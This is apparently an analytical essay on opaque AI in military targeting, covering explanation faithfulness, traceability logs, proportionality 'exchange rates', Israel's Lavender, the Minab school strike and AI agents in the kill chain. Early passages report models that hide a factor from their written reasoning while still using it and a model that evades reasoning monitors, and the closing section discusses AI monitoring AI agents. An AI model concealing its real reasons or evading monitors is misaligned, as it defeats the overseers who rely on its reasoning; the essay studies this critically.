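A military contractor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose reviewers object whenever a report cites a man's neighbourhood as evidence against him, so the contractor trains the model to avoid such reports. The model may learn to leave the neighbourhood out of its stated reasoning while still using it to score him. The reports would then look more lawful, and reviewers would find it harder to discover that his neighbourhood still counted against him.

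Training can also have the opposite effect. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes a method that teaches models to state when a cue in the question has influenced them. Models trained this way almost always did so, even for some kinds of cue left out of that training. This is encouraging, but it concerns cues that researchers know about and can plant, and they could not plant every misleading pattern in a city's phone records.

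Newer models depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without it, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Hard problems may still require models to write out some of their reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's report that Argon can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it evades them.

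#### Is unfaithful reasoning still useful?

The commander can check the facts a language model cites, just as she can with an analyst. If it cites three messages in which the man arranges an ambush, she can read them, whether or not they caused the score.

But faithfulness does matter for the messages she doesn't read. The man may have sent 4,000 messages, of which the model chose three. If the colonel's note led it to look for anything incriminating, it might have passed over a dozen messages that show the "ambush" to be a surprise party. The case against him would then be misleading even though the three messages were genuine. An army could reduce this risk by removing such notes from the file, or by having someone else search the messages for evidence that the man is innocent.

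### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Researchers seldom test explanations on the people meant to use them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, reported a test with people. The real share is probably higher, because the search detected these tests only if the title or abstract used certain phrases. An earlier review that they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had involved users. The tests that exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, others relied on two or three experts, and many simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable.

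The better experiments on explanations have found mixed results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimates. When that calculation was simple, they were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

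In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their results overall. Wood feared roughly the same would happen to soldiers.

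In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system. People accepted wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check.

These results fit together if explanations help mainly when they make checking easier. Anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. Similarly, if an explanation directs the commander to a message about an ambush, she can check it in a minute. An explanation that reads "calls 32, moves 32" looks like analysis and may reassure her, but it gives her nothing to check. None of these participants was deciding whether to bomb a building, and officers might be more careful or more tired. Training alone may not solve the problem, since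 Keswani and colleagues cite studies in which even experts misunderstood AI explanations, and another in which Air Force pilots worried that the explanations would be impossible to interpret.

### What stays opaque

Explanations most reduce the opacity that comes from a user's lack of training and from a model's size. A commander who knows no statistics can understand a counterfactual, and a readable scorecard lets everyone follow the final calculation. Explanations do little to reduce secrecy. A contractor can supply a heatmap or a written argument without letting the army examine the network. The army then can't scramble the weights or suppress a pattern to test whether the explanation is faithful.

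Explanations also leave opacity in principle. If the network relies on a quantity that no analyst has a word for, engineers can measure and even remove it, but they can only approximate it in words. The closest phrase might be "irregular habits", which would mislead the commander about what the network relied on.

She also cannot test before noon whether the explanation is faithful. The army has to test the method beforehand, on cases where engineers know what drove the score, and she has to trust that the result holds for this man. Under the same rule that applies to clean test records, the army needs about 300 tests without a failure, in conditions like those in the city, to show that a method misleads people in fewer than one case in 100. Unless the explanation directs her to evidence she can examine herself, she is trusting an explanation she cannot check instead of an unexplained score.

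## Why might a full record of a decision not replace human judgement?

An army that cannot get a trustworthy explanation before a strike can still keep a thorough record of it. Traceability, the term used in military policies, is the capacity to reconstruct afterwards which data, model, settings and people led to an outcome. This is a more modest aim than explaining a neural network, and armies could come much closer to achieving it. But even with a complete record of how a strike came about, an army may be unable to show that anyone weighed the lives at risk.

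The US Department of Defense made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. According to *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the relevant personnel must have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and auditors must be able to examine the methods, data sources and design documents. In 2021, NATO adopted a principle of "Explainability and Traceability", which commits NATO and its members to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for verifying and validating it. Its revised strategy restates the principle.

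Neither definition requires a record of any particular strike or specifies how much understanding is appropriate. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB interpret traceability more broadly, to include monitoring, auditing and logging, partly so that people can establish who is responsible for an error. A U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is more specific and would require records of target-selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, detailed enough for reviewers to check afterwards whether an attack complied with the rules. A separate clause would require a designated commander to exercise ultimate judgement over the use of force, so the bill's drafters evidently did not think records would be enough.

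Practice lags behind even the general principles. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's guidelines, but three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that the department's 2026 AI strategy puts speed first.

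### A perfect log of one strike

But suppose the army in the city keeps a perfect log. Besides scoring people, its software now estimates how many civilians a strike would kill and recommends whether to go ahead. After the strike on the man who scored 94, investigators open the log.

| What the log contains | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every call record, message and image that the software used, with its source and date | Check whether the evidence was genuine, up to date and about the right man |
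| An exact copy of the model and its training data | Run the model again, and find everyone else it flagged |
| The settings, such as the score at which the software flags someone | Find out who chose them, when and on what advice |
| The software's outputs, including its estimate of civilian deaths | Compare the estimates with what happened |
| What each person saw, said and clicked | Establish who knew what, who objected and who approved |
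| The weapon, the time of impact and a survey of the damage | Tell a badly chosen target from a bomb that missed |

If the man turned out to be a taxi driver, a full record would let engineers run the saved model on other drivers' records, discover that many score above 80, and take their names off the list before anyone bombs them. Investigators could also learn from the log whether an analyst had warned about taxi drivers in the spring and, if so, which officer ignored him. People might be more careful if they knew investigators would read the log.

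A perfect log doesn't make the model transparent, since an exact copy of the model is as opaque as the original. But the log removes much of the harm that opacity causes after a mistake.

### Tracking and tracing

Traceability sounds like one of two conditions that philosophers have proposed for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, writers on the subject came to agree that involving a person is not enough, because she may be unable to supervise a system that works much faster than she does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to say what else is needed.

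Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes this as a matter of degree, which depends more on how closely the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons than on how directly they steer it. Suppose the commander wants to spare the man's neighbours, and a family of six moves in upstairs. If the software makes the same recommendation as before, it isn't tracking her reasons, even if she has to press a button before every strike.

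Their "tracing" condition requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human who helped to design or operate the system. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision software, quotes a stricter version, under which the outcome must be traceable to somebody's "proper moral understanding". The log might show that the commander approved the strike at 6.14 a.m., but that record does not satisfy the stricter version if she did not understand what the software could and could not take into account.

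The log of a single strike is even less useful for assessing tracking, which concerns what the system would have done in different circumstances. Investigators can partly test this by changing the inputs to the saved model, for instance by raising the expected deaths from four to ten. But they can vary only the factors that the model takes as inputs. If local elders had arranged a truce for that afternoon and the software had no input for truces, the truce could not have affected its recommendation.

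*Reasons for meaningful human control* points out that the tracking condition is ambiguous. In the city, it would matter a great deal whether the software had to follow the reasons the commander has or the ones she ought to have. If she cares little about the neighbours, software that follows her attitudes will give their deaths little weight. We can say it should give them more only if we have some idea of how much a civilian's life should count against a military gain.

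### An exchange rate for lives

The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" harm to civilians but doesn't set a figure. Alan Schuller, a Marine Corps officer at the US Naval War College, discusses how a machine might apply such rules in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019). He thinks most military leaders would agree about the extremes. An army may not bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on the roof, but an army that refused every attack in which a civilian might die would lose the war. Between these extremes, people argue at length and accept that they won't agree. Armies could tolerate this disagreement because they left the decision to commanders and rarely questioned their judgement afterwards.

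Software that makes the decision needs something more definite. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so a program that compares them has to convert one into the other, and the conversion is in effect an exchange rate. Suppose developers score military advantage from 0 to 100, and the software recommends a strike whenever

advantage > weight × expected civilian deaths.

Killing the man has an advantage of 60, and the software predicts that four of his neighbours will die. If each death has a weight of 10, the deaths count for 40 and the software recommends the strike, but at a weight of 20 they count for 80 and it recommends against. The recommendation changes at a weight of 15. Whether the neighbours live therefore depends on whether somebody set the weight above or below 15, and that person could not have determined by measurement which was right.

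The log would contain the weight, the date and the name of the officer who approved it. Investigators could use it to confirm that the software had multiplied correctly, but not that 10 was the right weight for this man and this building, or that anyone had asked whether it was. If an officer set the weight a year ago and the software has since applied it to 3,000 strikes, the log contains a single human judgement for all of them.

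People can check a factual judgement after an attack, but they cannot learn from the rubble of the apartment building whether four deaths were excessive. Schuller imagines an unmanned submarine that attacks when signals, sounds and movements make it sufficiently probable that it has found an enemy submarine. Divers can later inspect the wreck and learn whether the classification was correct.

The numbers on each side of the formula also contain hidden judgements. Four expected deaths could mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10% chance of the building collapsing and killing 40. The formula treats these cases the same, but a commander might reasonably treat them differently. The advantage of 60 depends on what the army is trying to do, since killing a bomb-maker may matter a great deal before an offensive but very little just before a ceasefire.

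#### When nobody chose the weight

Developers could instead train a network on commanders' past decisions. Nobody would then choose a weight, but the network's recommendations would still imply one. Engineers could estimate it by holding the advantage at 60 and raising the expected deaths until the recommendation changes.

Suppose they find that the network recommends strikes in the north of the city when it expects five deaths but not when it expects six. The implied weight is between 10 and 12. In the south it accepts two deaths but not three, which implies a weight between 20 and 30. A southerner's life therefore counts for roughly twice as much as a northerner's, perhaps because past commanders cared more about the south. To discover this, someone would have to suspect a difference and look for it, because even a complete log of one strike would not reveal it.

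#### Doesn't the commander have an exchange rate too?

If the commander approves the strike herself, her decision is consistent with any weight below 15. A defender of the software could say that she too has assigned a weight to her victims' lives, only less openly.

There is some truth in this, but the software needs a weight before it can calculate a decision, whereas an observer decides first and works out her weight from that decision. Suppose she learns that one of the four neighbours is the only midwife in the district. The expected number of deaths is still four, but she may think the harm is now too great. The software's decision can't reflect this unless someone has already thought to include midwives in the formula.

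### Can people write moral judgement down?

Developers could add midwives to the formula, then doctors, then whatever else people thought of. This reply works only if they could eventually finish. In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that developers could not, in addition to making their argument about acting for the right reasons. They held that no set of rules captures morality well enough for someone without moral judgement to apply it correctly in every situation, so a machine that only follows rules will sometimes go wrong where a person of good judgement would not.

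Wood and Rebera defend a similar view, which they take from Aristotle. An experienced person of good character usually sees what a situation calls for without working it out from a rule, and she also sees when a rule has an exception. Their main example is the "naked soldier", who is caught bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He is a lawful target, and a targeting system might identify him correctly, but a human attacker may hesitate because the soldier is doing something so ordinary. Wood and Rebera argue that the system would miss this consideration, which might stop a person even if she wasn't looking for it, though they don't claim that it would be wrong to shoot.

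Engineers could add a detector for bathing, but the next soldier might be teaching a boy to ride a bicycle.

Schuller reaches a related conclusion from the engineering side. For the foreseeable future, he writes, AI will need goals that developers can express in numbers. They can express "Do not kill more than five civilians" this way, provided the system can recognise civilians, but they have to find numerical substitutes for "Do the right thing". He illustrates the danger of such substitutes with an imaginary robot called Surrender Bot, which enters enemy buildings with a powerful laser and learns how to make the soldiers inside surrender with as few deaths as possible. Its developers forbid it to attack anyone who is wounded or has surrendered. It might learn to destroy the soldiers' weapons, or it might learn to wound one man and leave him screaming until the others give up.

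The law forbids soldiers to cause unnecessary suffering, but Schuller thinks this rule would be even harder to express in numbers than proportionality, because there is no benchmark for how much suffering is too much. A robot might do something its developers forgot to prohibit, and a perfect log would still show that it had achieved its goal and followed all its rules.

#### What people cannot write down, a network may still learn

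Wood and Rebera argue that if people could codify these human abilities, they would probably have programmed them into machines already. This is weak support for their view, because developers use machine learning precisely when they can't write down the rules, as with the mortar in drone footage. By itself, the argument counts most heavily against a readable scorecard and may not count against an opaque network at all.

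The network has a different problem, which is the lack of agreed answers to train it on. People agree on which objects are mortars, so developers can train and test a network on labelled pictures. But if they train one on commanders' decisions about proportionality, they will be using answers that other commanders would reject. Schuller thinks people can't agree on where to put the line, but doesn't think an objective standard is impossible. If armies and their critics did agree on the answers to a thousand varied cases, a network might learn a good deal from them. It could still fail in cases unlike any of the thousand, where judgement matters most.

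### A limited supply of judgement

Wood and Rebera nonetheless think armies can use opaque systems responsibly, because a commander's capacity for judgement is limited at any given time. In their account, fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete this capacity, while experience makes it last longer. Rest restores it, so a commander is sometimes right to take a nap.

Wood and Rebera imagine a commander whose enemy is massing forces but has not yet attacked. She can cope with the present threats, but not if the enemy also opens a second front or sabotages her supplies. If that happened, she could carry on alone and start to make mistakes, or hand a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an AI system. They think she should use an opaque system only if she would otherwise exhaust her capacity for judgement and has no better alternative.

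This suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Shooting down a missile over open country rarely requires anyone to weigh lives against a military gain, so little is lost if the commander doesn't deliberate about it. She should focus her judgement on decisions such as bombing an apartment building, which always require that weighing.

Some critics think modern war moves too fast for people to judge each strike. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* notes that American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, and argues that people cannot verify so many. It adds that the Pentagon promises traceability and human judgement in its principles but doesn't explain what happens when these conflict with the pace of operations. But this is partly a staffing problem. If one officer needed half an hour to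 weigh each strike, 1,000 strikes would take 500 hours, which 63 officers could cover in eight-hour shifts. If each strike took a whole shift, the army would need 1,000 officers, unless it chose to strike fewer targets.

Wood and Rebera's test for whether a commander has delegated too much is less convincing. They imagine a meter of her judgement that runs from 100, when it is full, down to 0. If she has delegated anything, she should end the day close to 0, because otherwise she could have made more of the decisions herself. This seems dangerous in a war, since the enemy may attack that night. It also requires her to assess accurately how much judgement she has left while she is exhausted.

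Delegation might also weaken human judgement over time. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure way to protect a skill that commanders always hand over first. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz objects more broadly to the common assumption that technology is a neutral tool that its users control. In her view, people who work inside a system built for speed and efficiency start to reason in those terms, which leaves them less room to act as moral agents. For example, a commander who sees "60 against 40" at the top of every file might come to treat proportionality as a matter of subtracting one number from the other.

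### Could people set the weight in advance?

Armies already make some of these decisions beforehand by setting casualty ceilings. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on reporting by 972 Magazine, writes that Israeli officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender flagged. Developers could easily program such a figure into software, and the log would show who had chosen it.

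This reply shows that a person can weigh lives without looking at each case. A government that debates for a month how much risk to civilians it will accept may judge better than an officer with a deadline, and courts and legislators can read and criticise the figure it chooses. If the log traces the decision to a minister who understood what she was choosing, the tracing condition may also be met. Someone would then have weighed the neighbours' lives, though only as members of a large group.

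Whether that is enough depends on how the army uses the figure. If the ceiling of 20 is a limit, an officer may not approve a strike that would kill more than 20 civilians, and she must still decide whether five would be excessive. If it is a permission, any number up to 20 is acceptable and nobody makes that decision. Suppose that killing a lookout has an advantage of 10 on the army's scale. To accept 20 deaths for him, the software would need a weight below 0.5, a twentieth of the weight that allowed the strike on the man who scored 94. Whoever set the ceiling would be unlikely to defend this for a particular lookout. The legal test also depends on the advantage expected from the particular attack, which an average for all junior fighters does not provide.

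### Aren't people hurried and inconsistent?

Two commanders with the same file may reach different decisions, and the same commander may decide differently the day after burying her own soldiers. A fixed weight would protect the people in every building equally, which is a serious advantage because a family's survival shouldn't depend on which officer is on duty.

The objection is also right about haste. If what matters is that somebody weighs the case, an officer who approves a strike without thinking contributes nothing beyond the formula except a name in the log. The argument for human judgement is therefore a reason for an army to give people enough time to weigh each case, or to strike less often, rather than a reason to collect signatures.

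Inconsistent decisions are hard to interpret from the numbers alone. Suppose the commander accepts five deaths for an advantage of 60 on Monday, then refuses two deaths for the same advantage on Tuesday. Monday's decision implies a weight below 12 per death, and Tuesday's implies at least 30. She may have been angry on Monday, or one of the people at risk on Tuesday may have been the local midwife. She can tell whether the difference came from a lapse or a good reason. Software could therefore calculate the weight each decision implies and, before the strike, prompt her to explain any sharp difference from her earlier decisions. The army would gain much of the benefit of consistency while a person still made the decision.

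### What if AI learns to deliberate?

Schuller's claim that AI needs numerical goals relied on a conversation with researchers at OpenAI in January 2018 and is now dated. Developers still train language models with numerical scores, but anyone can give a finished model instructions in ordinary words. If an officer asked one to argue against the strike, it might mention the midwife even though nobody had programmed it to look for midwives. Such a model need not apply the same weight to every case. The exchange-rate argument therefore doesn't prove that a machine could never weigh lives well, and the argument from codifiability seems to describe older systems more than a permanent limit.

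For now, an army would struggle to find out whether a model deliberates well. There is no set of correct answers on proportionality to test it against, and its written reasoning may leave out what actually drove its recommendation. But suppose a panel of experienced commanders, lawyers and aid workers read hundreds of decisions without knowing who made them, and rated the model's as highly as those of the best officers. If the model's written reasoning also accurately reflected what drove its recommendations, the log would contain a careful judgement about this man and these neighbours.

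Schuller would presumably be satisfied, since he thinks a weapon's effects matter more than the process behind them. Wood and Rebera would not be, because they hold that a machine can take over a person's task but never her responsibility. If they are right, the neighbours are owed a decision by someone who can be held responsible for it, which even an excellent machine can't provide. This objection doesn't depend on the machine judging poorly, so people who care only about how well a decision protects civilians have little reason to accept it.

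### Is the problem opacity or delegation?

Most of these arguments count against delegating the decision, whether or not the system is opaque. Even if the army posted the formula, with its weight of 10, where everyone in the command post could read it, nobody would have judged whether four deaths were too many to accept for this man. Conversely, an opaque network that only estimates how many people are in a building can leave all of the weighing to the commander.

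Opacity makes it harder to challenge what the army has delegated. A commander who thinks a weight of 10 is too low can object to the printed formula before the strike, and a legislature can order the army to change it. If the weight is hidden in a neural network and differs between the north and the south of the city, they may not know there is anything to object to.

Opacity can also prevent a commander from using her judgement even when the army has formally delegated none of it. Suppose the rules reserve every decision about proportionality for her, but the software gives her only a score of 60 for the military advantage of killing a man and an estimate of four civilian deaths. Without knowing what the man does, she can't judge what his death would achieve this week, or whether the army could arrest him next month instead. She can only choose how much weight to give each civilian death,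 multiply by four and compare the result with the score, as the software would have done.

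## Do people who approve an opaque system's targets exercise judgement?

Armies that use software to propose targets generally say that a person makes the final decision. That person exercises judgement only if their approval depends on the facts of each case, so that they would approve a strike on a fighter but refuse one on a taxi driver to whom the software gave the same score. Telling the two apart takes time, and approvers in recent wars seem to have had little of it.

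O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. An officer who spent 20 seconds approving each target would get through 1,000 in under six hours. If three people instead spent an hour on each, reading the file, looking for recent evidence and discussing the civilians nearby, 1,000 targets would take 3,000 person-hours.

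We can't infer from the rate of strikes how long anyone thought about them, since planners can work on a list for months before a war and many officers can review targets at once. We also need to know what the approvers did. Journalists have investigated this in two cases, Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza and the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

### Twenty seconds a name

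In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers described using AI to choose targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. After that, the officers said, nobody had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone.

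One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and dealt with dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. B.'s check could not catch these mistakes, because the person who now had the phone was also male.

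The test on several hundred names also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%. On a list of 37,000, the software would have marked roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people by mistake. This estimate holds only for the threshold that staff tested. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran out of targets, and that the list included police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined membership more broadly. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so the error rate was probably higher on those days.

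The army had also set in advance the maximum number of civilians who could be killed along with each junior militant, and the officers said that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. If a score determined who the man was and a preset limit determined how many others could die with him, the approver had very little left to judge.

B. nonetheless gave a serious argument for relying on the software. Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But people still chose the threshold and the casualty allowances, and another officer thought the allowances were so permissive partly out of revenge. If that officer was right, the software was applying rules that people had set partly in anger.

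Israel's military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said analysts must verify every target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the systems. It still finds that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

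Citing other reporting from 2024, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that early claims that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required. The two accounts partly agree, since +972's sources also described a policy of tolerating errors, not a deadline that the software imposed. Another RUSI commentary says that Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. But a lawyer who signed off on 300 targets in a 12-hour shift would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

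If the officers' account is accurate, the main failure was one of policy, because the army had the raw intelligence but didn't require anyone to read it. A scorecard showing why each man was on the list would not have helped an officer who had no duty to look at it. The officers also knew what usually caused the mistakes, so opacity can't be the main reason they failed to catch them.

### The school in Minab

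On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry.

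The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that builders had finished walling it off by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military. Planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

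Palantir's Maven combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff prepare and coordinate strikes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that, with Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the attack, relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this.

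Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Former military officials blamed humans and old data, not AI, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system chose the school independently. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said humans keep final authority over what to attack.

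Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months when Bloomberg's article appeared in September, but O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November. The public therefore has to rely on what anonymous officials chose to tell reporters.

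#### Was opacity to blame?

Outdated data was the most direct cause. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, the school would probably have come off the list, even with the same software and the same hurry.

Haste made the error harder to catch. With another hour, someone might have opened a recent satellite image, although more time would not have helped a person who believed Maven had already checked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also removed a possible safeguard when he cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, from ten people to one at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, and officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

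A more transparent model might have made little difference. It would have shown that the site was on the list because a database recorded it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but this would have helped only if it also showed the age of the record and somebody noticed. The staff who overestimated Maven needed to know which checks the software performed. They could have learned this from a one-page description, without understanding a neural network's weights.

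Opacity may still have played a part, since nobody has publicly explained how the site got onto the first day's list. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Nobody has established whether Claude drafted one for Minab. If it did, the draft could have correctly described a Revolutionary Guard base as a lawful target, and a lawyer who read it without checking the site would have approved the same mistake.

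### How readily do people defer to a machine?

Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's incorrect output, as B. would have done whenever he approved a militant's brother as a target. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as Central Command's staff did if they took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the intelligence was current.

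People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Simply telling officers to distrust their software would therefore be a poor remedy.

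Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant had to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one from a picture that hid some or all of its features. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

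People changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more trusting and a lot may make them more careful, although few participants were near the top of the scale. Confidence also mattered, as people who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

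Changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias, because the advice was often right, and these figures don't separate good changes from bad ones. People in the experiment could look at the aircraft themselves, and they had to commit to an answer before they received any advice. The commander in the city sees the score of 94 first and has little else to go on, so she may defer to the software much more often than they did.

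Soldiers may do better than the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm's advice more appropriately. Their training may be the reason, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers from a group of 529. Their survey took about 12 minutes, whereas B. described doing dozens of checks a day while his superiors shouted for more targets.

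#### Why accurate software is hard to supervise

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This could make it hard for an army to combine a highly accurate system with careful human approval, because people may check the system less carefully as it improves.

Her record of refusals can make this worse, because even a good reviewer's refusals can be mostly mistakes. Suppose the commander reviews the list of 900 fighters and nine civilians, and rejects six of the civilians and only 5% of the fighters. She has made 51 refusals, of which 45 are mistakes. Her superiors might conclude from that record that she should stop interfering, even though she has spared six civilians and whoever lives with them. Explanations from the system might not make her more accurate, since they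 can also persuade people to accept bad advice.

### When an agent chooses the evidence

The officers who used Lavender could at least have read the intelligence behind a name if the army had required it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that some newer systems, agents built on language models, would leave even well-intentioned approvers with no real judgement to exercise. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps towards it, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and tries again.

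Her main example is data fusion, which means joining intelligence into one picture. Lattice, a platform from the American company Anduril, already does this, though there is no public evidence that it relies on a language model. Davidovic expects armies to use agents for this work because people must specify older software's goals in advance. A commander could tell an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. In an AI strategy published in January 2026, the Pentagon promised to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

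In Davidovic's view, these agents take over initiative and interpretation from people. The agent decides which sensor to use next, when it has enough evidence and whether to consult a person at all. It also interprets the evidence. If a drone shows four vehicles but an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks, the agent decides whether the discrepancy is an error or a clue. It interprets the commander's instructions too, breaking them into smaller goals and reordering these as events unfold. Because it remembers earlier events, it may treat two apparently identical situations differently. An observer then can't easily tell whether it had information she lacked or made a mistake.

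Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgement over a strike is meaningful only if it helps to explain and justify why the army struck this target and not another.
2. The explanation lies mostly in the aims of the operation and the intelligence about possible targets.
3. When an agent fuses the intelligence, it interprets the aims and selects and interprets the intelligence.
4. So the person who approves the strike no longer exercises meaningful judgement over it.

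Davidovic considers the objection that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that nobody has to decide every step. But the agent then makes so many of its own choices that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's would explain why a particular building became a target.

One objection is that people could also watch the agent while it works. She takes this seriously, but thinks no human could follow so many decisions in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI system. The people supervising that monitor would judge whether the software was performing as expected, not whether a man is a fighter. She leaves open whether this oversight could be enough.

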